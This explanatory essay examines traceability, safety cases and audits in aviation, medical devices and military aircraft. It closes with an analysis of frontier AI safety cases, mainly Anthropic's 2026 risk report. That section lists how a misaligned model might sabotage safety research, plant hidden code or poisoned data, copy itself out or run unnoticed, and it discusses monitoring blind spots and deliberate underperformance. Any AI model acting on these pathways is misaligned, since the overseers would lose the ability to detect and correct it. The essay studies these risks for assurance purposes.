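Tracing could have helped at two points. An engineer who compared the system requirement with the software requirements linked to it would have had a fair chance of noticing that they left out the part about false signals. Later, a link from the requirement to a dated test result would have shown that the leg test came before the rewiring.

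Both benefits depend on someone reading what is at each end of the link. The software had requirements for detecting a landing, so the system requirement could be linked to them, and a program that only looked for empty cells would then have found none. It is unknown whether the project's matrix contained this link.

Somebody on the Mars lander project had written down the danger of false signals, but the warning was lost before it reached the programmers. For the A330 of Qantas flight 72, however, Airbus's engineers had never written anything about spikes 1.2 seconds apart, so a reader comparing the documents would have found nothing missing.

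### Are real matrices complete?

So far the argument has assumed that companies produce the links the standards ask for. Two studies suggest that many don't.

*Strategic Traceability for Safety-Critical Projects* (Mäder, Jones and colleagues, 2013) examined the trace data in 10 submissions that manufacturers had prepared for the FDA. This is the analysis Rempel recounted earlier, which found serious deficiencies in almost all of them. The researchers identified nine widespread problems that made it harder for regulators to judge a product's safety promptly. They concluded that weak trace data creates doubt about a product instead of confidence.

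The second study, *Mind the Gap* (2014), by Rempel, Mäder and two colleagues, covered seven safety-critical projects from the car, aviation, medical and space industries. The researchers took one guideline from each industry, worked out which kinds of document it requires a project to link, and compared these rules with the links in the projects. None of the seven projects fully conformed to its guideline.

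The sample of seven projects was small and wasn't random. Even if 35% of all such projects conformed, a random sample of seven would include no conforming projects about 5% of the time. The finding is strong evidence that full conformance isn't the norm, but it can't show how rare full conformance is.

It also doesn't mean the seven systems were unsafe. *Software and Systems Traceability for Safety-Critical Projects* (edited by Cleland-Huang, Rayadurgam and colleagues, 2015) reports on a seminar where researchers and engineers discussed the gap. In a talk there, Cleland-Huang argued that the guidelines are partly to blame, because they call for links between almost every pair of document types and give weak reasons for each. Six document types make 15 possible pairs, but five sets of links are enough to connect them in a chain. Engineers who can't see the point of the other ten leave some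 of them out. Certifiers tend to accept the shorter version, so companies learn that they can deliver less next time.

Engineers told Cleland-Huang that they often add links late, mainly to show compliance. Links added late miss most of the benefit Mäder and Egyed measured, because programmers have already done the work the links would have helped with. Rempel adds that companies still base important decisions on such links, including decisions about what a change will affect.

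These findings weaken the inference, made in the earlier cases, that approved software has complete traceability. An approval shows that the regulator was satisfied with the trace data, but the regulator may have accepted less than the standard requires. Complete traceability is still a reasonable guess for the A330, because Airbus generated much of its code automatically from formal requirements. For the insulin pumps and their apps, the evidence shows only that they probably had a traceability analysis, possibly with gaps.

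Traceability can't be blamed for a failure if companies never applied it fully, as with the Mars Polar Lander and perhaps the missing AOA Disagree alert on the 737 MAX. But filling every empty cell in the matrices would not have added the missing cause of the A330's data spikes or corrected the requirement that let one sensor control MCAS.

### What the aircraft safety record can prove

The safety record of airliners is the best argument for a process built on trace links. When Rushby reviewed that record in 2011, no passenger crash had been blamed on software. Software had also prevented crashes. Terrain warning systems had largely eliminated accidents in which a disoriented crew flew a sound aircraft into the ground. Such accidents had once caused half of all aviation deaths.

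Yet the objectives in DO-178B, the edition then in use, concern only what Rushby calls correctness. Safety requires perfection, meaning software that would never have a safety failure however long it ran. An assessor can't prove a program is perfect, but the evidence gathered under DO-178B might justify believing it probably is.

That belief can be turned into a limit on the chance of failure. A program is either perfect or imperfect, so:

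P(failure) = P(failure given perfect) × P(perfect) + P(failure given imperfect) × P(imperfect)

Perfect software doesn't fail, so the first product is zero. If the assessor then uses cautious estimates for the two remaining quantities, the result is an upper limit:

P(failure) ≤ P(imperfect) × P(failure given imperfect)

Better development lowers the first quantity on the right-hand side, the chance that the software is imperfect. Testing lowers the second, the chance that imperfect software fails on a demand. Regulators of nuclear protection systems assume that the software is imperfect, which sets the first quantity to 1, and typically require enough random testing to show that it fails less than once in 1,000 demands. If they accepted that good development had reduced the chance of imperfection to 1 in 10, testing would only have to show fewer than one failure in 100 demands, which is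 much cheaper.

Aircraft certification gives no credit for testing the failure rate and in effect treats imperfect software as certain to fail. To meet a limit of 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion) failures per hour, DO-178B would therefore have to reduce the chance that the software is imperfect to about 10⁻⁹.

Rushby doubted that DO-178B, even at its highest level, reduces the chance that software is imperfect to 10⁻⁹. Several incidents had involved software, and the aircraft concerned had flown far fewer than a billion hours, so the real failure rate might be about 10⁻⁷ per hour or worse. Manufacturers test complete aircraft heavily, although the standard gives them no credit for it, and Rushby thought this testing could plausibly keep the chance of failure, given imperfection, below 10⁻³. Dividing 10⁻⁷ by 10⁻³ gives a chance of imperfection of about 10⁻⁴, or 1 in 10,000, which is impressive but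 100,000 times worse than 10⁻⁹.

The answer depends heavily on the 10⁻³, which is an informed guess. Here is the same division with other values.

| Assumed chance that imperfect software fails | Chance of imperfection that gives an overall rate of 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1 in 1,000 (Rushby's figure) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 |
| 1 in 10 million | Certain |

(Rushby admits to cutting corners here, including the difference between failures per demand and failures per hour.)

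The last row is not absurd. The A330's flight control software had a flaw, yet its one accident amounts to a rate of only about 4 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour. If every program on every airliner had a flaw that showed up as rarely, the overall rate would still be below Rushby's 10⁻⁷. A good safety record therefore can't show that the requirements are right, because requirements with mistakes that only rare circumstances expose would also produce a good record.

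#### Other reasons for the good record

Even if the safety record were perfect, DO-178B would be only one of the reasons. Rushby gives several others. Investigators study every accident and incident, and the lessons go into later standards. Airliners resemble one another, and major innovations arrive in generations 10 or 20 years apart, which gives slow-moving committees time to keep up. Few companies build aircraft systems, and most of them have long experience and take safety seriously for its own sake. Airbus and Boeing also worked closely with their suppliers, so problems were less likely to be missed where one company's work met another's.

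Rushby worried that some of these advantages were already weakening as companies outsourced software to places without the same safety tradition and supervised their suppliers less closely. Medical devices have fewer such advantages because they vary much more than aircraft do.

DO-178B also requires reviews, tests and version control, and nobody has certified a comparable fleet with everything except the trace links. Some of the benefit comes from combining these practices. For example, one Level A objective requires engineers to write tests from the requirements and then show that those tests exercise nearly every decision in the code. Rushby points out that this tests the code thoroughly and also forces the requirements to be about as detailed as the code. The links make it practical to compare the requirements with the code, but they would achieve little without the tests.

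Rushby found that flawed requirements, rather than programming errors, cause essentially all software failures in flight. Programmers in every industry make errors, so some should appear among these failures if the process did nothing. Their absence suggests that DO-178B, including its trace links, is very good at catching departures from the written requirements, though Rushby adds that it does so at great cost.

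The evidence is weaker than it sounds, because companies don't publish their internal data and outsiders learn about a flaw only after an incident. The label "flawed requirement" is also easy to apply in hindsight, because almost any failure looks avoidable once somebody imagines a requirement that covers it.

#### After the 737 MAX

The two 737 MAX crashes ended the record that Rushby described, unless "software error" excludes bad requirements.

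By a rough calculation, those two crashes put the MAX's crash rate at least about 300 times above the tolerable rate for a catastrophic condition. Airlines received the first MAX in May 2017 and had fewer than 400 when regulators grounded the type 22 months later. If 400 had flown day and night from the start, they would have accumulated about 6 million hours, which works out to one crash per 3 million hours. The true rate was higher because the aircraft did not fly continuously and most were delivered later.

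The accidents support Rushby's diagnosis, because the flaw was in the requirements. They fit less well with the explanations for the good record. Boeing was one of the most experienced manufacturers, its delegates knew the system well, and the 737 was a familiar design with relatively modest changes. This may even have made people less suspicious. Boeing itself decided that one sensor was enough for MCAS, so the flaw did not arise from a gap between Boeing and an inexperienced supplier.

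### Which faults does tracing reduce?

The evidence supports different answers for different faults.

| Fault | Does tracing help? | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A programmer changes the wrong code, or misses code that also needs changing | Yes, substantially | Mäder and Egyed's experiment |
| The code departs from a written requirement | Probably | The open-source study, and the lack of programming errors among aircraft incidents |
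| A requirement loses part of its meaning on the way to the programmers | Yes, if somebody reads both ends of the link | Mars Polar Lander |
| The code faithfully implements a bad requirement | Very little | MCAS |
| Nobody has listed the hazard, or one of its causes | Almost never | Qantas flight 72 |

Traceability therefore makes software safer by removing faults in the first three rows. The benefit depends on how much of the remaining danger is in those rows, and that share shrinks as a company gets better at tracing. Better links, and tests that match them, would help a lot at a company that still ships programming errors, as the makers of the insulin pump apps apparently did. An aircraft manufacturer that has removed nearly all such errors would benefit less from another thousand links, because most of its remaining risk is in the last two rows.

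No published study appears to have compared the accident rates of similar systems with better and worse matrices. Such a study would be hard to do in aviation because there are too few accidents to compare. There are plenty of recalls in medicine, but the matrices stay in the manufacturers' files and the FDA's.

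## Do safety cases and outside audits avoid the same failure?

A matrix does little about bad requirements and missing hazards, partly because it has no column for reasons. In a safety case the developer has to write the reasons down, so a reader who disagrees can point to the step that fails.

In a safety case for the infusion pump's battery, the developer would have to explain why passing an alarm test at 20% charge shows that a nurse always gets 30 minutes' warning. If nobody has measured how long a 20% charge lasts in an old battery, the argument has a visible gap. The FDA hoped to expose much the same kind of gap when it asked pump makers for assurance cases.

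Standards rest on arguments too, as Rushby points out, but the people who write a standard seldom record them. If a product has an unusual feature that the standard barely covers, nobody may notice, because the regulator only has to check whether the evidence satisfies the standard. A safety case can address that feature directly. However, many experienced people contribute to a standard, while a safety case may draw only on the experience of the people who wrote it.

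According to the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, British nuclear operators have had to write safety cases since a 1965 law. Offshore oil operators followed in 1992, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, who led the inquiry into the fire, wanted operators to use the safety case to prove to themselves that their work was safe. In September 2002 new regulations made safety cases compulsory for British military aircraft.

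### The loss of Nimrod XV230

The Nimrod was a maritime reconnaissance aircraft, and XV230 was the first to enter service with the Royal Air Force (RAF). On 2 September 2006, XV230 had just refuelled in mid-air over Afghanistan when two warnings went off almost together, one for fire and one for smoke or hydraulic mist. *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (Haddon-Cave, 2013) recounts that the crew sent a mayday call and turned towards Kandahar. The fire was in a part of the fuselage that nobody could reach, and the aircraft exploded six minutes after the first warning, killing all 14 people on board.

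Charles Haddon-Cave, then a barrister, investigated for two years at the government's request and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). He concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed through a valve during refuelling, run back along the outside of the aircraft and seeped into a bay containing a duct of very hot air. Engineers had created this danger in three stages, fitting the duct in about 1969, an air-conditioning unit that drew air from it in about 1979, and permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989.

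The Military Aviation Authority, the regulator set up after the review, notes that the valve and the duct both operated as designed. If the review is right about the fuel, nothing on the aircraft had broken, and both parts would have passed tests against their specifications.

#### How the safety case was written

BAE Systems, the successor to the Nimrod's manufacturers, carried out the first two phases of the safety case. The Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team carried out the third, with QinetiQ, a defence technology company, as independent adviser. The work ran from 2001 to 2005. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, adds that the safety case cost several hundred thousand pounds and that nobody at RAF Kinloss, where the Nimrods were based, took part. Few people there knew it existed. The full version was available on only one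 computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site.

BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified" in the work it delivered, according to the review's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. Hazard H73, a fire started by the hot duct, was both "Open" and "Unclassified".

The hazard was listed, but its entry was visibly unfinished, the kind of gap that a simple check for empty cells would find. But according to the review, at handover meetings in 2004 BAE Systems gave the impression that the job was complete and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open. The project team had put a relatively junior person in charge of the task, did not read the reports carefully, and accepted the work during a PowerPoint session. Later the team worked through the outstanding hazards and rated H73 "Tolerable",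 which closed the entry without any change to the duct.

QinetiQ was supposed to provide a second opinion, but it never clarified its role and sent a poorly briefed representative to the critical handover meeting. It then signed off the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports. People at both organisations had therefore approved the safety case without properly checking it.

In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), BAE Systems accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its own procedures, and apologised.

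#### False statements about the aircraft

The safety case also contained basic errors of fact. The Military Aviation Authority's manual describes these four:

| In the safety case | On the aircraft |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the bay | The bay had neither |
| The hot duct was in use only while the engines started | It was routinely in use throughout the flight |
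| Insulation kept the duct's surface cooler than the air inside it | The insulation had gaps, and some parts of the ducting had none |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | The fleet had 30 such leaks a year in 1988, and by 2006 about one a fortnight |

A Nimrod pilot could have corrected the second statement from memory, a mechanic could have checked the first and third by opening the bay, and simple arithmetic would have tested the fourth. If the fleet flew 20,000 hours a year, a rate of one leak per million hours would mean one leak every 50 years. Even if the figure was meant for each coupling separately, 30 leaks a year would require 1,500 couplings on every aircraft.

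The false claim about fire suppression probably did the most harm, because anyone who believed it had less reason to worry about how a fire might start.

The safety case also omitted the possibility that fuel from the overflow valve could run back into the bay, although earlier flights had shown fuel escaping from that valve during refuelling and re-entering the fuselage further back. A team that closed H73 conscientiously might have dealt with leaking couplings and still missed the more likely source of fuel.

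#### Why nobody looked harder

The review found that almost everyone involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Writing the safety case therefore became a paperwork exercise to document what they thought they already knew.

The 30 years were also weaker evidence than they sounded. The Nimrod had carried permanent refuelling equipment only since about 1989, so the design had about 12 years of history when BAE Systems began work, and only flights with refuelling tested the overflow route. Suppose 5,000 such flights had passed without a fire. If the true chance of a fire were one in 1,700 flights, a risk no air force would knowingly accept, a safe run that long would still happen about 5% of the time.

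### Do safety cases encourage their authors to fool themselves?

Nancy Leveson, an engineering professor at MIT, considers this a general weakness of safety cases and criticised them in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). The first of her objections listed in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a conclusion already reached and to discount the rest. An engineer whose job is to show that an aircraft is safe has a conclusion before starting work. Hobbs goes further in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (2015) and says researchers have shown that producing a safety case free of the bias is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible.

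Leveson debated the point in 2014 on a mailing list for safety engineers, in a thread titled *NYTimes* after a newspaper opinion piece. A message from Daniels (2014) records the exchange. Leveson also objected on practical grounds that the US government would not pay for enough regulators able to evaluate safety cases, and that some of the American companies promoting them hoped to escape the rigorous hazard analysis that existing rules required.

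Les Chambers, an engineer who had written a safety case for an underground railway, replied that every approval system has the same bias, because the developer always selects the evidence it presents to a regulator. Leveson answered that a company following a prescribed process has no evidence to select. Ladkin (2014), in *NYTimes*, asked why, in that case, the FAA's designated engineers would not suffer badly from confirmation bias.

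The 737 MAX suggests that Chambers and Ladkin were right on this point. Boeing followed a prescribed process for MCAS, but its engineers still chose the assumptions, including the four seconds allowed for a pilot to respond. A prescribed process can usefully force a company to do an analysis it would rather skip, but it can't make the engineers doubt their own inputs.

#### What defenders of safety cases concede

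Tim Kelly, whose research at the University of York helped to shape modern safety cases, described many of the problems in 2008, before Leveson's paper and the Nimrod review. According to the Military Aviation Authority's manual, Kelly's article *Are Safety Cases Working?* sets out seven traps. One is the "apologetic" safety case, which a company writes after finishing the design, when any serious discovery would be too expensive to act on. Another is a diagram in which a box claims that all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated, citing the hazard log as proof. That claim has the same limitation as complete traceability, because it covers only the hazards that somebody identified.

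Kelly also warned of an imbalance of skills. Companies train people to build safety cases, but the system works only if somebody equally capable looks for flaws in the argument.

Wilkinson, who had regulated North Sea oil platforms after Piper Alpha, argues in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* that the main defence against confirmation bias is a regulator who challenges the written safety case. He accepts that the bias is a real problem and says it is why the British and Australian offshore systems rely so heavily on this challenge. He adds that both countries seem to have given their regulators higher status and pay than the United States did. This only partly answers Leveson, who doubted that the US government would ever pay for such a regulator.

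Leveson and Wilkinson also disagree about the results of safety cases. Leveson writes that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson replies that the paper gives no source for this and that published North Sea figures don't support it. Leveson's favourite counterexample is SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which has an excellent record without safety cases. Wilkinson objects that one navy running a few classes of similar submarines can write detailed rules for them, but oil platforms differ greatly and belong to many companies.

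Neither side has strong evidence. Wilkinson cites a 2003 review of British experience in which some companies said they had never thought about their operations in such a structured way until they wrote a safety case. This benefit is plausible but self-reported. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020), three York researchers who favour the method, call the evidence for its value poor and the objection about confirmation bias credible. They add that nobody has settled whether most other safety activities work either, because the effect is very hard to measure, and that managers are unlikely to pay for the same safety work twice to compare two methods.

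### Bad reasoning and false facts

If a safety case states its argument, a reviewer can at least check the logic. In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006), William Greenwell, John Knight and two colleagues checked the logic of real safety arguments, including those for a plan to fly aircraft closer together in height over Europe and a proposal to bury radioactive waste in Swiss clay. They found fallacies and compiled a list of common ones for reviewers with no training in logic.

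Several fallacies fit the Nimrod case. Arguing from ignorance means treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety, as people did with the 30 years of flying. People also ignored counter-evidence in the leak records. Fallacious composition means concluding that a whole is safe because each part is. The valve and the duct were each harmless until engineers put one ahead of the other.

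The study shows that specialists can publish a formal safety argument with flawed reasoning that an outside reader can find. It covered only a few arguments, so it doesn't show how common fallacies are elsewhere. It also doesn't show that the systems were unsafe, because a bad argument can still have a true conclusion.

Checking the logic of the Nimrod safety case would have caught only some of its problems. "The bay has a fire suppression system, so a fire there will not spread" is a reasonable inference, but the bay had no such system. A reviewer could find the fallacies by reading the document, but would have had to look at an aircraft to find that the system was missing.

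### Safety work that could not have changed anyone's mind

QinetiQ's review is an example of what Drew Rae and Rob Alexander call "probative blindness" in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety* (2017), meaning safety work that makes people more confident without telling them anything that justifies the confidence. In law, evidence is "probative" if it helps to prove something. An adviser who signs without reading would sign for a dangerous aircraft as readily as for a safe one, so the signature is not evidence of whether the aircraft is safe.

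Such a signature can be worse than no review, because other people assume it means something. Suppose a manager thinks that 20% of aircraft types have a serious flaw, and that a careful adviser would reject four in five of those and approve the rest. Out of 1,000 types, 200 would have a flaw, and the careful adviser would approve 40 of them along with the 800 sound ones. Since only 40 of the 840 approved types would be flawed, the manager lowers the estimate to about 5% on seeing the signature. If the adviser never opened the reports, the right figure is still 20%. The manager now underestimates the danger by a factor of four and has less reason to pay for another review.

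A review that finds nothing wrong can be good evidence of safety if it could have found a fault, as when a car passes a crash test. It is hard to say what result would have counted as a failure for the Nimrod. BAE Systems delivered a safety case with 40% of its hazards open, and both the project team and the adviser accepted it.

### What auditors checked at a breast implant factory

QinetiQ advised on a single safety case, but auditors who inspect companies regularly under rules set by law can also miss serious problems. In the best-known case in European medicine, the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the gel in its approved design. The fraud went on for years before French inspectors uncovered it in 2010. Roughly 300,000 women worldwide had PIP implants.

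In Europe, private organisations called notified bodies, rather than governments, assess the manufacturers of most medical devices. Governments authorise these bodies, and each manufacturer chooses and pays its own. PIP used the German company TÜV Rheinland. Under the procedure PIP had chosen, TÜV Rheinland examined the design documents and audited the quality system, meaning PIP's procedures for buying materials, making implants and checking them. It made eight announced visits to the factory between 1998 and 2008. It did not test implants or examine PIP's business records.

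PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, told French police that staff hid the evidence before the auditors came. A French court convicted Mas of aggravated fraud in 2013. It is unknown whether PIP's files had complete traceability, but even files that matched the approved design would not have described the gel PIP actually used.

#### What the courts said

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who received PIP implants in 2008, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that checking PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have shown that the company was not using the approved silicone. Germany's highest civil court asked the EU Court of Justice what European law required of a notified body.

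In February 2017, the Court of Justice ruled in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or go through a manufacturer's business records, but had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations if it had evidence that a device might not comply with the law. The court also said that notified bodies exist partly to protect patients, but left each country to decide when patients could claim damages. Schmitt lost in Germany later that year. French courts were divided for years, and in 2021 an appeal court in Paris held that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

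The ruling is a fair reading of the law as it stood, but it meant that auditors had to examine products and invoices only when there was evidence of something wrong, and that evidence was in the products and invoices. An auditor who looks only at documents the company has prepared for the visit will seldom find a reason to look further.

European lawmakers changed this in a 2017 regulation, which requires notified bodies to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and to test a sample of products. Even at one visit every five years, product tests are powerful against a fraud like PIP's. If half the implants in the warehouse contained the wrong gel and a laboratory could tell the gels apart, testing five implants chosen at random would give a 97% chance of finding at least one with the wrong gel. Rereading the purchasing procedure would not improve the chance of detecting the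 fraud.

### Audits as ritual

Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, had described this pattern more than a decade before the PIP scandal became public. *The Audit Society* (1997) is about how auditing in Britain spread from company accounts to hospitals, universities and much else. Power argues that auditors in these fields increasingly check an organisation's systems for controlling its work, and spend less time checking the work itself. This costs less and doesn't require expertise in surgery or teaching. Organisations respond by producing records that auditors can check. In Power's account, the audit becomes a ritual that reassures outsiders whatever the auditors find.

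Power's book interprets a social trend and doesn't measure how often audits fail, but people who worked with audits had noticed the same problem. At the inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash, a former railway inspector, Major Holden, testified that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and did not check what was happening on the ground. In his experience, they seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. Haddon-Cave quotes this evidence and lists auditors' focus on process rather than substance among the general faults of military safety cases.

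The habit also appears outside large engineering projects. London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance* compares the Nimrod case with that of a butcher whose products caused an outbreak of food poisoning. The butcher had a written hazard analysis, as food law required. It included a claim that meat was cooled at a physically impossible speed, and it left out the handling of bought-in products, where the outbreak started. The inspectors missed both problems.

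### Why did the auditors miss it?

These failures look alike from outside, but they have different causes, and fixing one cause may leave the others untouched.

| Cause | Example | What might have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | TÜV Rheinland was not obliged to test implants | A duty to test products |
| Access | PIP's staff hid evidence before announced visits | Surprise visits, and invoices from suppliers |
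| Time | A presentation stood in for reading the Nimrod reports | Paid reading time before the meeting |
| Skill | Inspectors accepted an impossible rate of cooling | An inspector who knows how fast meat cools |
| Who pays | PIP chose and paid its own auditor | A regulator that assigns the auditor |
| What counts as a finding | An auditor can easily report a missing signature, but not a weak argument | Permission to report doubts without citing a broken rule |

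The outside reviews in the Nimrod and PIP cases failed for different reasons. In the Nimrod case, QinetiQ was advising the Ministry of Defence, the customer, so the manufacturer was not paying for its approval. QinetiQ could also have read BAE Systems' reports. A wider scope or better access would have achieved little, because it did not use what it had. TÜV Rheinland might have audited PIP's procedures diligently and still missed the fraud, which lay outside them. It could have asked for invoices, but the rules did not require it to.

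The effect of payment is harder to judge. A manufacturer that can replace its auditor can obviously put pressure on it, and the same concern applies to AI developers that choose their own assessors. But in the Nimrod case, the customer paid and wanted the safety case finished. An auditor is under pressure whenever the payer would rather not hear bad news, whether the payer is the company being audited or its customer.

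The evidence about time pressure is the weakest. The Nimrod review blames people for not reading the reports, but its summary doesn't say whether they had enough time to read them. The record can look the same whether people lacked time or interest.

The last cause in the table affects even a skilled auditor with plenty of time. Ben Hutchinson, Sidney Dekker and Drew Rae studied it in *Audit masquerade* (2024) by reading several hundred corrective actions that companies had to take after safety audits. Most dealt with paperwork, such as updating a form or completing a record, and few dealt with a physical danger. Reports alone can't show which dangers the auditors overlooked, and some of the sites may have had few. But paperwork faults are easy to write up because the auditor can name the clause and the missing document, and the company can correct them within days. An auditor who thinks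 a hazard analysis is shallow has a harder task, because the company may have followed every clause, and the form then has no place to record the concern, however serious.

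## Where can a frontier AI safety case be complete on paper and wrong?

Companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, now publish arguments about how dangerous those models are. The companies have nothing as detailed as DO-178C to follow, so each largely decides for itself which dangers to list and what evidence to offer.

The safety case came to AI from older industries. In 2024 Joshua Clymer and three colleagues sorted the arguments a developer might make into four kinds: the model cannot cause a catastrophe, controls around it would prevent one, it could cause one but can be trusted not to, or trustworthy AI advisers vouch for it. Anthropic, which makes Claude, now combines the first three.

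### What the companies publish

A safety framework is a developer's published rules for judging and limiting severe risks from its models. Anthropic's first dates from September 2023, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, explains how version 3 works with two other documents. One is a roadmap of safety goals, which Anthropic says are not hard commitments. The other is a risk report, due every three to six months, in which the company makes its case for how much risk its current models pose.

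Anthropic also publishes a system card with each new model, mainly to report test results; other developers often call theirs model cards. A risk report covers several models and is meant to give an overall judgement, so it is the closest of these documents to a safety case. Anthropic wrote a pilot version in October 2025 and the first regular one in February 2026. The second regular report, *Risk Report* (2026), came out in August and is 186 pages long.

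### The argument in Anthropic's August 2026 report

The August report covers three dangers: misaligned models, AI that automates research, and chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic makes its most formal argument about misalignment. It calls a model's computation misaligned if a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to Anthropic's written principles for the model.

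A model with access to an organisation's systems could tamper with them, or with the organisation's decisions, in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely later. Anthropic lists eight pathways. A model could deliberately do poor safety research or sabotage particular studies. It could plant hidden code or poisoned training data to help future misaligned models. It could copy itself to outside computers or keep running unnoticed inside the company. It could also undermine other AI developers or major governments.

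Anthropic then divides misalignment into three kinds. Known misalignment is the kind it has reason to think exists. Unknown misalignment is either pervasive, meaning that it appears across a wide range of situations and ought to show up in testing, or context-dependent, meaning that its triggers are narrow enough for tests to miss. For each kind:

expected harm = chance that it occurs × harm if it occurs × share of the harm that nobody prevents

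The total is the sum over the three kinds, plus whatever the eight pathways leave out and whatever somebody causes deliberately. The claims form this tree:

- The risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low.
  - Misalignment that arises by accident and follows one of the eight pathways
    - Known misalignment
      - Claim 2: the expected harm is low. Evidence: the misbehaviour seen so far, which Anthropic finds concerning but far short of catastrophic.
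      - Claim 5: safeguards are likely to prevent a catastrophe. Evidence: monitoring of the models' work inside Anthropic, reviews of code, and sandboxes, which are sealed-off computing environments.
    - Unknown pervasive misalignment
      - Claim 3: severe cases are very unlikely. Evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments in which researchers trained models to misbehave, an examination of the training process, and alignment tests.
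      - Claim 6: safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe. Evidence: largely the same safeguards, with less confidence in them.
    - Unknown context-dependent misalignment
      - Claim 4: the expected harm is low. Evidence: weaker versions of the evidence for Claim 3, and the number of steps a model would have to get right.
      - Claim 5 applies here too.
  - Misalignment that follows some other pathway
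    - Claim 7: the threat modelling is sufficient. Evidence: Anthropic's own search for pathways.
  - Misalignment that somebody engineers on purpose
    - Claim 8: the risk is low. Evidence: a judgement that this would be hard to do undetected and that few people would want to.

Claim 1 supports several branches. It is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight Anthropic relies on. The evidence is that models did badly when tested on reasoning without leaving a trace and on disguising their actions.

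#### How much depends on one claim

Much of the evidence for the other claims is that Anthropic looked for misalignment and didn't find it. That is reassuring only if the models can't hide misalignment. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic accepts this and says many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false.

Suppose, using invented figures, that Claim 1 is 90% likely to be true, and that the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 if it is true and 1 in 100 if it is false. The overall chance is then about 1 in 900, and 92% of it comes from cases where Claim 1 is false. Better evidence for Claim 1 would change the total a lot, while more evidence for Claims 2 to 6 would hardly change it if that evidence also assumed that models can't hide things.

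Claim 5 has a similar weakness. For most pathways, Anthropic reasons that a misaligned model would probably have to try several times, that monitoring would cover many of those attempts, and that staff would respond after catching one. If each attempt has a 10% chance of detection and the model makes 20, the chance of catching at least one is 88%. But this assumes that the chances of detection are independent. If all 20 attempts fall within a blind spot in the monitoring, the chance is zero.

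#### Is the list of pathways long enough?

Claim 7 has no counterpart in a requirements traceability matrix. It resembles a separate argument the FDA recommended to pump makers, which was that their hazard analysis was complete. By including it, Anthropic gives readers a specific claim to dispute.

However, the support for it is weak: mostly that Anthropic thought carefully and found these eight pathways. Most participants in the London warfarin experiment were also confident in their lists, yet each list missed many of the risks the other group found.

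Mowshowitz rejects the claim for a different reason. He argues that because Anthropic has prepared for these eight pathways, they are a poor guide to how it would cope with one it hasn't considered. He also objects that the definition of misalignment excludes honest mistakes and sloppy work, which could do great damage even if the model had none of the intentions the pathways describe.

This is a fair criticism of the claim's scope. But Anthropic's conclusion covers only misalignment as the company defines it, and a model that breaks something through carelessness may need different safeguards from one that hides its purpose. Even so, a reader who sees "low" at the top of the tree may assume it covers both risks.

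#### What "low" means

Anthropic rated this risk "very low" in February and "low" in August. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that senior people at the company argued for and against the change. Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but raised the rating because recent incidents had made it less certain.

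The ratings have no published numbers attached, so nobody can check them the way Rushby checked DO-178B against a rate of one failure in a billion hours. Adding numbers may not help much yet. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), Barrett and colleagues applied Assurance 2.0, a method Rushby helped develop, to an argument that a model could not give much help with cyberattacks. They found it difficult to express confidence as a number, although trying to do so could improve the argument by making people look for reasons it might be wrong.

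Outsiders also see little of the evidence. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the company's internal version of the report.

### Are these documents checklists?

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High threshold, for models that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical threshold, for models that could create new ones. Staff describe test results and safeguards in separate reports, and an internal advisory group reviews both before company leaders decide.

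One of OpenAI's conditions for tracking a danger is that it can measure the danger. In a traceability matrix, this would mean that a hazard gets a row only if somebody can fill in its test column. The condition keeps the list practical but leaves out dangers that are hard to test for. OpenAI puts some of those, including models that deliberately underperform, on a separate list for further research.

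The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" for dangers that include cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. When a model reaches one of the relevant levels, the company reviews a safety case before releasing the model. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, the review also covers large-scale use inside the company. A model that stays below every level needs much less argument.

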